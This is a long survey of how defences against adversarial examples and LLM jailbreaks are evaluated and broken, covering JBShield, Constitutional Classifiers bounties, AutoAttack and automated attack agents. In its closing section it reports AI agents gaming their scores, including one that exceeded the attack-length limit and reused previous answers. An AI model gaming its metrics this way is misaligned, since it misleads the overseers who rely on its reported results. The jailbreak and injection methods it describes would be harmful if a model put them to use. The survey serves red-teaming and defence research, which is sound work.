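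Designers who learn of a break often repair the case they were shown. Some train the model on the inputs that beat it, but this approach failed for early image classifiers and again for language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful robustness, and only to the kind of attack it searches for. SABRE's designers instead repaired their code three times, and each repair left or created another flaw.

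A successful attack may not show why a defence failed. Carlini doesn't explain why reversing the attack's steps beat the fourth version of SABRE. He suggests that retraining may have reversed the gradients, or that the part that reconstructs the image now behaves differently. Someone trying to repair that version would know that it fails but not what to change.

SABRE's accuracy on spoken commands rose under attack, which Carlini took as a sign of a faulty test. The designers replied that SABRE filters more strongly when it finds more noise, so it cleans recordings under attack more thoroughly than ordinary ones. That is possible in principle, but it is a poor explanation of SABRE's apparent robustness, because accuracy on pictures fell to 0%. SABRE also scored about 93% in a setting where no classifier can beat guessing. The designers agreed with the theory but said it doesn't guarantee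 that any attack will find the harmful pictures, which amounts to conceding that the 93% measured how well their attacks worked, not how robust SABRE was.

### Breaks that taught something general

The best-known general lesson from breaking defences concerns gradient masking. It is general because critics found the same mechanism in many defences and identified symptoms that researchers can now look for in defences nobody has attacked yet.

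Carlini and Wagner beat ten detectors with adversarial examples that lacked the properties the detectors looked for. They concluded that those properties, which researchers had thought could reliably distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary pictures, weren't essential to adversarial examples.

After these breaks, it was still possible that detection was easier than robust classification and that people had just done it badly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which would be a much more surprising thing to have. He counts a detector as robust on a picture if it accepts the original with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. The resulting classifier never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2.

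Suppose the detector withstands changes of up to 8 steps in each value of a picture, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker alters an ordinary picture *x* by up to 4 steps, which gives *x̂*. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within 4 steps of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
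3. If there is no such picture, guess.

The search can't come up empty, because *x* itself lies within 4 steps of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other picture *x′* first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$D(x,x')\;\le\;D(x,\hat{x})+D(\hat{x},x')\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

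So *x′* is within 8 steps of *x*, and the detector correctly labels every picture it accepts within that distance. The new classifier is therefore right on every picture where the detector was robust. The same reasoning shows that a code protecting messages from noise can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Nobody could run this classifier, because the search in step 2 covers up to about 10^2931 pictures for a single CIFAR-10 picture. Tramèr uses it to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. He compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best known classifier at half the distance. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% rate of false alarms, a 19% rate of missed attacks and a 5% error on ordinary pictures. These add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 limit of 4. The best known classifier reached 10% at a limit of 2.

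The table shows this and some of his other comparisons, with the figures for classifiers as they stood in 2021 or 2022.

| Data | Limit claimed for the detector | Claimed accuracy of the detector | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
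| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any then known, and none of the papers mentioned such an advance. Tramèr concludes that either these teams had made a breakthrough by accident or their claims were wrong. The first row is the defence with a separate detector for each label, which the critics of 2020 had initially expected to survive.

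His proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 do. The size of a sticker placed on an object does not, so the proof doesn't cover defences against stickers. It doesn't cover jailbreaks either, because they have no original input to measure from. He also reads each paper's results as claims about every possible attack, although most of the designers had tried only a few fixed ones.

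The most debatable step is using the theorem to cast suspicion on impressive detectors. The theorem only guarantees a classifier that has unlimited computing time, and such a classifier may be easy to build. Tramèr says that nobody knows, but argues that more computing doesn't seem to help. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures and does much worse on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by data. The theorem's classifier needs no more data than the detector did. If someone found a way to gain robustness from more computing time, an impressive detector would no longer be suspicious.

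Passing the check is weak evidence that a defence works. The detector at 8/255 in the table passed because it claimed no more than the best classifiers could do, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it completely in 2020.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Derya and Sunar both broke and repaired JBShield, so their work is a useful test of whether a break can guide a repair. JBShield reads a language model's internal state as it processes a prompt and computes two scores, one for how much the state resembles that of a harmful request and one for how much it resembles that of a known jailbreak. It raises an alarm only if both scores are high. Its designers had reported that in some settings no attack succeeded, including attacks aimed at the detector.

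Derya and Sunar searched for added text that kept the first score low and left the second high, so that the alarm, which requires both to be high, did not go off. They report success rates of up to 53.4% on the model Llama-3-8B, but count only the 88 of 100 prompts for which the search produced a candidate. Of all 100 prompts, the attack succeeded on 47. JBShield also has a second part that adjusts the model's internal state when a score is high. With that part running, the highest reported success rate fell to 30.7%.

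Attacks on five versions of JBShield, each built with a different amount of calibration data, had success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. This is good evidence that the weakness lies in JBShield's rule rather than in unlucky thresholds. This kind of evidence was missing for SABRE.

The paper's explanation of why the attack works is less well supported. The paper argues that an attacker must both evade the detector and suppress the model's tendency to refuse. But one of its attacks targeted only the detector, and it succeeded on 47 of 94 candidates (50%), or 47 of 100 prompts.

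The successful attack prompts shared a pattern in the model's internal state. Earlier research had identified a *refusal direction* in that state, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Along this direction, the attack prompts fell between the two groups at one layer of the network and had drifted towards the harmful group by a later layer, while ordinary prompts of either kind stayed on their own side. The new detector, called Representation Trajectory Verification, therefore measures each prompt's alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, 15 numbers in all. It flags any prompt whose numbers are unusual for both groups, and leaves the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

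Derya and Sunar's detector caught all 164 of the attack prompts that had beaten JBShield or been created to beat it, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81%. Neither result is much evidence of robustness, because Derya and Sunar designed the detector after studying prompts of this kind. They therefore attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it works. Their two attacks succeeded on 4% and 7% of prompts and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

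The 7% is probably too low an estimate of what an attacker could do. The search stopped after 600 steps, and the average attempt used 514.5, so many attempts reached the limit. The attacks also tried only to make prompts look harmless, although the detector also lets through prompts that look like ordinary harmful requests. Derya and Sunar point out that the successful attempts took only 181 steps on average and infer that the remaining prompts are inherently hard, but with only seven successes this is a guess.

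An attacker could also use an older method, PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. This produces fluent text that looks harmless to both detectors. The new detector caught 58% of PAIR's prompts and JBShield caught 77%. Some of the 42% that the new detector missed may not have made the model do anything harmful, so that figure isn't an attack success rate. But a sensible attacker would try PAIR before putting 13 times the effort into a tailored search. On six of the nine older attacks, the new detector did as well as JBShield or better, and unlike JBShield it didn't need examples of each attack in advance.

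The break did show Derya and Sunar what to replace. JBShield failed because an attacker had to defeat only one of its two conditions, at a single layer, and their new detector has neither weakness. They tested it on one model, and they designed both tailored attacks themselves.

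## Is a defence that can be beaten still worth having?

Some attacks got past Derya and Sunar's new detector, but they needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attacks on JBShield. Some researchers judge a defence like this only by whether an attacker can defeat it, while others consider how hard that is, because real attackers run out of time, money or patience.

### Attackers with unlimited effort

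Suppose an attack on an image classifier takes three days on a processor rented at $2 an hour. The $144 bill won't deter anyone with a serious reason to attack, and next year's attack may take an hour. By this argument, a defence that takes a few days of computing to beat is not secure. Athalye and colleagues take a similar view when they reject limits on the attacker's computation. Such limits also make it easy to claim too much. Xiao and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All with attacks of 20 to 40 steps, so they could truthfully have claimed that it withstood 40 steps, but an attacker could run 400.

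In his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compares the attack success rates that different fields accept, using figures he credits to David Evans. Cryptographers want an attack to have a one in 2^128 chance of success, and call a system broken if the chance doubles to one in 2^127. In systems security, a one in 2^32 chance is acceptable and a one in 2^20 chance means the system is broken. In machine learning, a defence is acceptable if half of all attacks succeed, and broken only when they all do.

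But the cryptographers' standard also depends on how much computing an attack takes. Trying every possible key would eventually break a 128-bit key, but cryptographers accept this because it would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second. Their objection to a defence that falls after a few days of computing is that a few days is far too little.

### Making an attack cost more than it is worth

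Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, describe lessons from examining deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They apply the *work factor*, a computer security principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Designers usually can't make a system perfectly secure, so they try to make an attack take more money or effort than it is worth to the attacker. For example, someone who can upload a file to an image classifier can replace the picture, while someone who has to fool a camera needs a projector or a specially designed object. The second attack is still possible, but it takes much more money or effort and may not be worth the trouble.

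A defence may also be worth having because it stops unskilled attackers. A fixed list of known jailbreaks is a reasonable test of what someone could do by copying, though a poor test of what a skilled attacker could do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a test of filters the company trained to block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% of the time with the filters.

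### A small failure rate and many attempts

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. A designer could truthfully say that this defence blocks 99% of attempts, although most people could beat it with an afternoon of repeated attempts.

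Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose 1% of attackers always succeed and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but retrying helps nobody. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than if the attempts were independent. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to record how many attempts each person made as well as the overall success rate.

Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They suggest that systems stop responding after several wrong inputs. If a service closes an account after three failures, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 3% chance per account. But an attacker with 100 accounts gets 300 attempts and has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get.

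Limits on attempts also do little to stop attackers from practising on other targets. In the threat model that Shi and colleagues used for Gemini, the attacker develops an injection on invented conversations and sends the victim only the best version. They assumed no query limits and no monitoring.

### Counting queries

Shi and colleagues counted how many queries each of their three attacks made to Gemini before finding its most successful injection. The attacks were TAP, Actor-Critic, in which one model improves another's attempts, and Beam Search, which adds random tokens. Gemini 2.5 had been trained to resist injections, unlike Gemini 2.0.

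| Attack | Task | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| TAP | Calendar | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 540 | 1,560 |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Beam Search | Email | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 125,188 | did not succeed |

Of the attacks that worked on both models, only one needed more queries on the newer model, Gemini 2.5. The training was still not useless, because the attacks' best injections usually worked less often on Gemini 2.5. On the email task, Beam Search used 12,519 queries on each model, but its success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2%. Query counts are hard to interpret unless the tester first fixes a success rate and then counts the queries needed to reach it.

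Queries are also cheap. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. The same injection worked across many conversations, so an attacker could reuse it on many victims without paying again.

### Counting hours

People's time costs more than queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on Anthropic's filters, describes a two-month programme that offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.

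Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reported hours that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this may be too high. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The programme still paid out $95,000 for partial successes.

That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. No amount of effort would beat a system that refused everything, so the effort needed to beat a defence means little without its refusal rate. Anthropic later reduced the added refusals to 0.38% of traffic, in a version it tested mainly with automated attacks.

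In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. If the challenge had ended after five days, the defence would have looked completely successful.

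The 3,700 hours isn't the time a real attacker would need. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether the answers they obtained were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged throughout the challenge.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of four later versions. It counts a serious weakness whenever an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

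| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Attempts per weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is weak. If it were only as strong as the separate filters, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming independent attempts. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

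Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and the person who found its one serious weakness took 30 hours. Someone planning an attack can't know in advance whether they will be that lucky or skilled, so the 30 hours understate what a typical attacker should expect to spend. The 1,736 hours may overstate what an expert would need.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production system or for the version that ran a low-compute filter first. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute filter, using substantial effort and automated tools. So the programme's result reflected the abilities of the people it had recruited, and stronger attackers existed.

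The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own experts attack companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. It also reports that protection varies greatly between companies and subjects, and that more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack.

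### How much does the attacker need?

Simon Willison, who writes a technology weblog, was disappointed that these tests mostly count universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show concerning gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues consider a non-expert attacker who needs help with nearly every step of a long process and can't tell whether an answer is correct. Their best participant obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting the help needed at each of ten steps, the chance of getting it at all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Their own model is more favourable to the attacker because it includes partial information at steps where full help isn't obtained.

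But if the attacker can try each step five times and recognise a good answer, the chance per step rises to 99% and the chance of completing all ten to about 90%. Retries probably help less than this in practice because some questions are harder than others. Attackers succeeded on the hardest question in the programme in only four reports, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Still, an expert who needs help with only one step may not need a universal jailbreak, so Willison's objection is strongest for that kind of attacker.

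A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten their earlier filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. These losses make the attacks less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

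### Layers and reactions

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues combined a filter that reads the model's internal state with a separate model that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the errors of these two filters overlapped less than those of two text-reading models, and the combination stopped more attacks than either filter alone.

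Shi and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined Gemini 2.5's training with a warning in its prompt. TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 6.2% with both, 94.6% with the training alone, and 10.8% with the warning alone on Gemini 2.0. The 6.2% is for one attack on one task, so a different attack might do better.

A defender can also react to an attack. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its filters, and update the filters when it discovers a weakness. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that if an attacker commits to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, a defender who moves second can collect examples of the method's output and train on them. An attacker who moves second can design around the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did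 with ten detectors. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented much of that dispute.

Responding to an attack works only if the defender notices it and controls the system. An injection that doesn't trigger a filter may go unnoticed. According to the AI Security Institute, developers of downloadable models can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people already have.

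### Why cost estimates go out of date

Finding an attack usually costs much more than repeating it. If it takes *F* hours to find an attack that *n* people then use, and *v* hours to apply it each time, the average cost per person is

$$\frac{F}{n}+v$$

For example, if an attack takes 30 hours to find and five minutes to apply, a lone attacker needs just over 30 hours. If 1,000 people share it, the average time is less than seven minutes per person. A newcomer needs only five minutes, because the search is already over.

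The AI Security Institute's comparison shows the same effect. Its experts beat the earlier system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference in time therefore comes from what other attackers had published. If someone published the new attack and the company didn't fix the weakness, repeating it might also take minutes.

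Attackers' tools also improve, so even an unpublished attack may become easier to rediscover. Estimates of the effort an attack takes should therefore be dated and repeated. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is meant to assess deployed systems continuously by rewarding universal jailbreaks, and it also encourages reports of jailbreaks that are already public.

A temporary defence can still be valuable. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay cheap, widespread misuse, and that governments and others can use the time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on how they use it.

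### The cheapest attack

An attacker who wants to save effort will choose the easiest attack, which may not be the one researchers study. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences against small changes to images study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, can try to get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers will tolerate either as long as they can follow the fight. A defence against pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't make either trick harder.

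Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they are free to change. Some can make only changes that nobody would notice, others must preserve the content or avoid suspicion, and some can submit anything they like. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security motive to give at least one realistic example of an attacker who faces the rules those researchers chose.

Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying deployed systems. They found that simple attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

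Carlini and colleagues argue that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum test for a defence. Their argument is convincing when the attacker controls the file, as the streamer does, because anyone who can crop a video can also alter its pixels slightly. It is weaker when the attacker is a thief wearing a mask in front of a camera. The thief can't set each pixel to a chosen value, so a face-recognition system could fail the test and still recognise everyone who tried to fool it with a mask.

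## Who should attack a defence, and can the work be automated?

The designers of a defence are usually the first people to attack it, and often nobody else does. They hope the attack will fail. If it succeeds, they change the defence and run the attack again, and they write the paper once the attack fails.

A report that an attack failed can mislead readers even if everyone is honest. Suppose an attack beats a weak defence nine times out of ten, and a team tries ten versions of an idea, all of them weak. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version survives. The paper would describe that version and truthfully report that the attack failed. Readers who knew about the other nine could discount the result, but papers rarely mention discarded versions.

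Outside critics have no stake in the defence, but they also have little reason to test any particular one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers don't usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes RobustML, a website that listed designers' claims and relied on outsiders to send in attacks. Outsiders did so too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field.

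### What released code changes

Testing someone else's defence without their code takes a lot of work. The critics who re-examined the 2018 conference defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them. Access to code had improved by 2020, when the designers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had published their code or supplied it on request.

A critic who has only a defence's code must retrain the model, which may produce a slightly different one. With the trained weights, the critic can attack the same model that the designers tested. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein used the original weights where they could and otherwise retrained from the released code. Several designers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, so the results leave out some of the defences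 that are hardest to check.

Released code may also no longer run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 papers that proposed clearly different image defences and had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. They stress that this doesn't mean the other papers were wrong. Often they couldn't install the outdated software that the code needed.

### A standard set of attacks

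Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on any defence without adjusting it. Their package, AutoAttack, tries four attacks on each picture:

- **A self-adjusting PGD.** It starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and continues from the best picture so far.
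- **The same search with a different loss.** It uses the margin loss that Croce and Hein rescaled to resist gradient masking, and aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- **FAB.** It looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again trying nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack.** It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, and for 48 of them it gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The exception was a model whose designers had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of their figure. For 13 models, the reported accuracy was more than ten points too high, and for eight of those it was more than 30 points too high. In a separate test on nine randomised models, Croce and Hein modified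 AutoAttack to average over the random choices, and it lowered the reported figure for all nine.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why the four attacks need to differ. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for the version that Croce and Hein tested. FAB didn't fool the model on any picture it had labelled correctly, while the two PGD attacks cut its accuracy to 40% and 32%. Square Attack, which doesn't need a gradient, cut it to 20%, and all four together cut it to 18.5%. Someone later ran Square Attack from 30 starting points and cut it to 7.4%.

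Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. It is much better than letting designers choose their own attack settings, but a designer can still run AutoAttack on ten versions of an idea and publish the one with the best score.

### The leading scores in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. They run the attacks themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has reached beside the AutoAttack result.

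Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from their ranking: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation each time they classify an image. Standard attacks often fail on these for reasons unrelated to robustness, and a reliable test would need an attack written for each defence. They admit that the exclusions may bias the ranking, since it leaves out any useful defence of these kinds, but they accepted this so that readers could trust the results.

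In April 2026 the leading model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its designers used adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04% on the same test, so adversarial training has improved a lot. But the leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first. On RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best model scores about 43%.

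### Defences that overfit to the test

Designers eventually optimise for a fixed set of attacks. If they keep every change that raises the AutoAttack score, they will keep some that make the model more robust and some that only make adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues expected this, so they asked for outside attacks.

Several defences in their rankings add a component to a model that was already ranked. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network. Another defence adds a "neural ODE" block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each model with and without the new component, using the lowest known accuracy for the original model.

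| Component and data | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each of these components appeared to make the model more robust when tested with AutoAttack, but made it slightly less robust under the best known attack. The better attacks were simple. Against MeanSparse, the attacker used BPDA to approximate the new operation's gradient, and against the neural ODE block, the attacker reused adversarial examples made on the original model.

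Only four of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 ranking have a best known accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack score. AutoAttack may therefore be reliable for most defences that RobustBench admits. But the ranking doesn't show how many people tried a tailored attack on each of the other 94, and probably nobody has tried one on some of them.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious case in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. The defence they attack gives a CIFAR-10 classifier 20 labels instead of 10, adding a "dummy" twin for each real one. Its designers train the classifier to put adversarial examples of a cat, for example, in the dummy cat class, which it then reports as cat.

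Suppose an altered picture of a cat scores 4 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. A standard attack tries to raise some other label above "cat". It has done that here, but the classifier still answers "cat". To fool it, the attack has to satisfy

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+10})\;-\;\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+10\}} z_i\;<\;0$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the score for label *i*, *y* is the right label and *y* + 10 is its twin. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that pushes down both scores and gives more weight to whichever is higher. The attack cut the accuracy of a leading defence of this type from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%, well below what plain adversarial training achieves. The defence makes no random choices and has usable gradients, so RobustBench's three exclusions would probably not have applied to it.

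This is the same mistake as the inconsistent losses that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020, except that here the loss came from a trusted package. Yu and colleagues say that such defences strategically exploit the standard test, but training the model to assign adversarial examples to the dummy class has that effect whether or not the designers intended it.

### Can a program write the adaptive attack?

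Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. That was reasonable for fixed packages like AutoAttack, but it is less clear that it applies to AI agents, which can read a defence's code and write new attacks.

*AutoAdvExBench*, published in March 2025, tests whether this work can be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 612,495 papers on a preprint server and used a simple text classifier to pick out about 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning. GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652, from which the researchers chose by hand the 211 that had public code. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences have several versions. They added 24 defences from an online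 course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to study.

The agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 pictures for each defence, and succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level. It worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that to PGD.

| Model running the agent | Course exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
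|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

Both agents did much better on the exercises. The differences between them are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the newer model was worse at exercises. The count of six is also uncertain, because one caption in the paper gives nine.

Most failures had little to do with the theory of attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and completed a working single-step attack on 13. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Agents that reached the attack stage never correctly repaired a masked gradient, though such repairs are a large part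 of what human attackers do.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't definitively break the published defence. With so many defences to set up, they may have chosen poor settings or used simplified versions.

Those agents ran on models that are well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a re-run with 2026 models. More recent research has mostly studied language models, with much stronger results. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of 33 published attack methods, their past results and a program to score new methods. Each agent wrote a new search algorithm, tested it, looked at the result and tried again, usually about 100 times.

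One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published attack got it to pass 19 of 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen during development. The best algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 got it to pass 32, and the best from a separate run got it to pass 30. These figures are somewhat inflated, because *Claudini* reports the most successful algorithm from each run, apparently as measured on the same 40 requests. It also chose the best published attack this way, but from fewer candidates.

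The agents also developed algorithms on three unrelated small models, which they tried to make print random strings. The best of these algorithms then succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The attacker had full access to the weights and only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an assistant send an email.

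This doesn't quite contradict Tramèr and colleagues. The agents never saw Meta-SecAlign while they were developing the algorithm, so they had built a better general search rather than working out how that defence might fail. *Claudini* says that most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started from the whole library of attacks, but only 2.12 when it started from a single old one (lower is better). An agent like this will probably be weaker against a kind of defence that nobody has attacked before.

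*AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer to testing the 2020 claim, because it generates injections automatically for a particular assistant and defence. On an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, it got past four of five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero, all except Progent. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) had an AI agent look for weaknesses in two widely used coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex. With one attempt per new case, the attacks it found succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best automated search. But on one of the paper's three benchmarks, attack texts that other researchers had already published did about as well as the agent's.

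A program can now do much of the work of adapting an attack to a language model defence, at least when it gets a score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still recommend including human attackers when testing language models, because people in their competition succeeded in some scenarios where the automated search failed. The evidence on image defences is older and much less favourable to automation.

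### Agents that cheat

AI agents also have a conflict of interest, because they try to improve whatever score they are given. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 attempts. It then lengthened the attack string beyond the allowed limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attack run from the previous best answer. The score on the development task improved, but the attack did no better on new requests. An agent running GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target string into the attack's starting text. This was within the rules, but the researchers excluded it because it gave no insight into attack algorithms.

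Cheating of this kind is easy to catch when the agent claims a success, because anyone can check the attack on the original defence. An agent's claim that it tried hard and failed is harder to check. Using an agent also doesn't remove the designer's conflict of interest, because a designer who wants a favourable result could give the agent a vague instruction or a small budget, or stop it early.

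### What happens to older verdicts

Old breaks still hold, but a defence that survived earlier tests may now fall to a stronger, cheaper attacker. The *AutoAdvExBench* agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees. At that price, researchers could re-test every defence whose code still runs, instead of choosing a dozen interesting ones, and get a much better idea of how often published defences fail.

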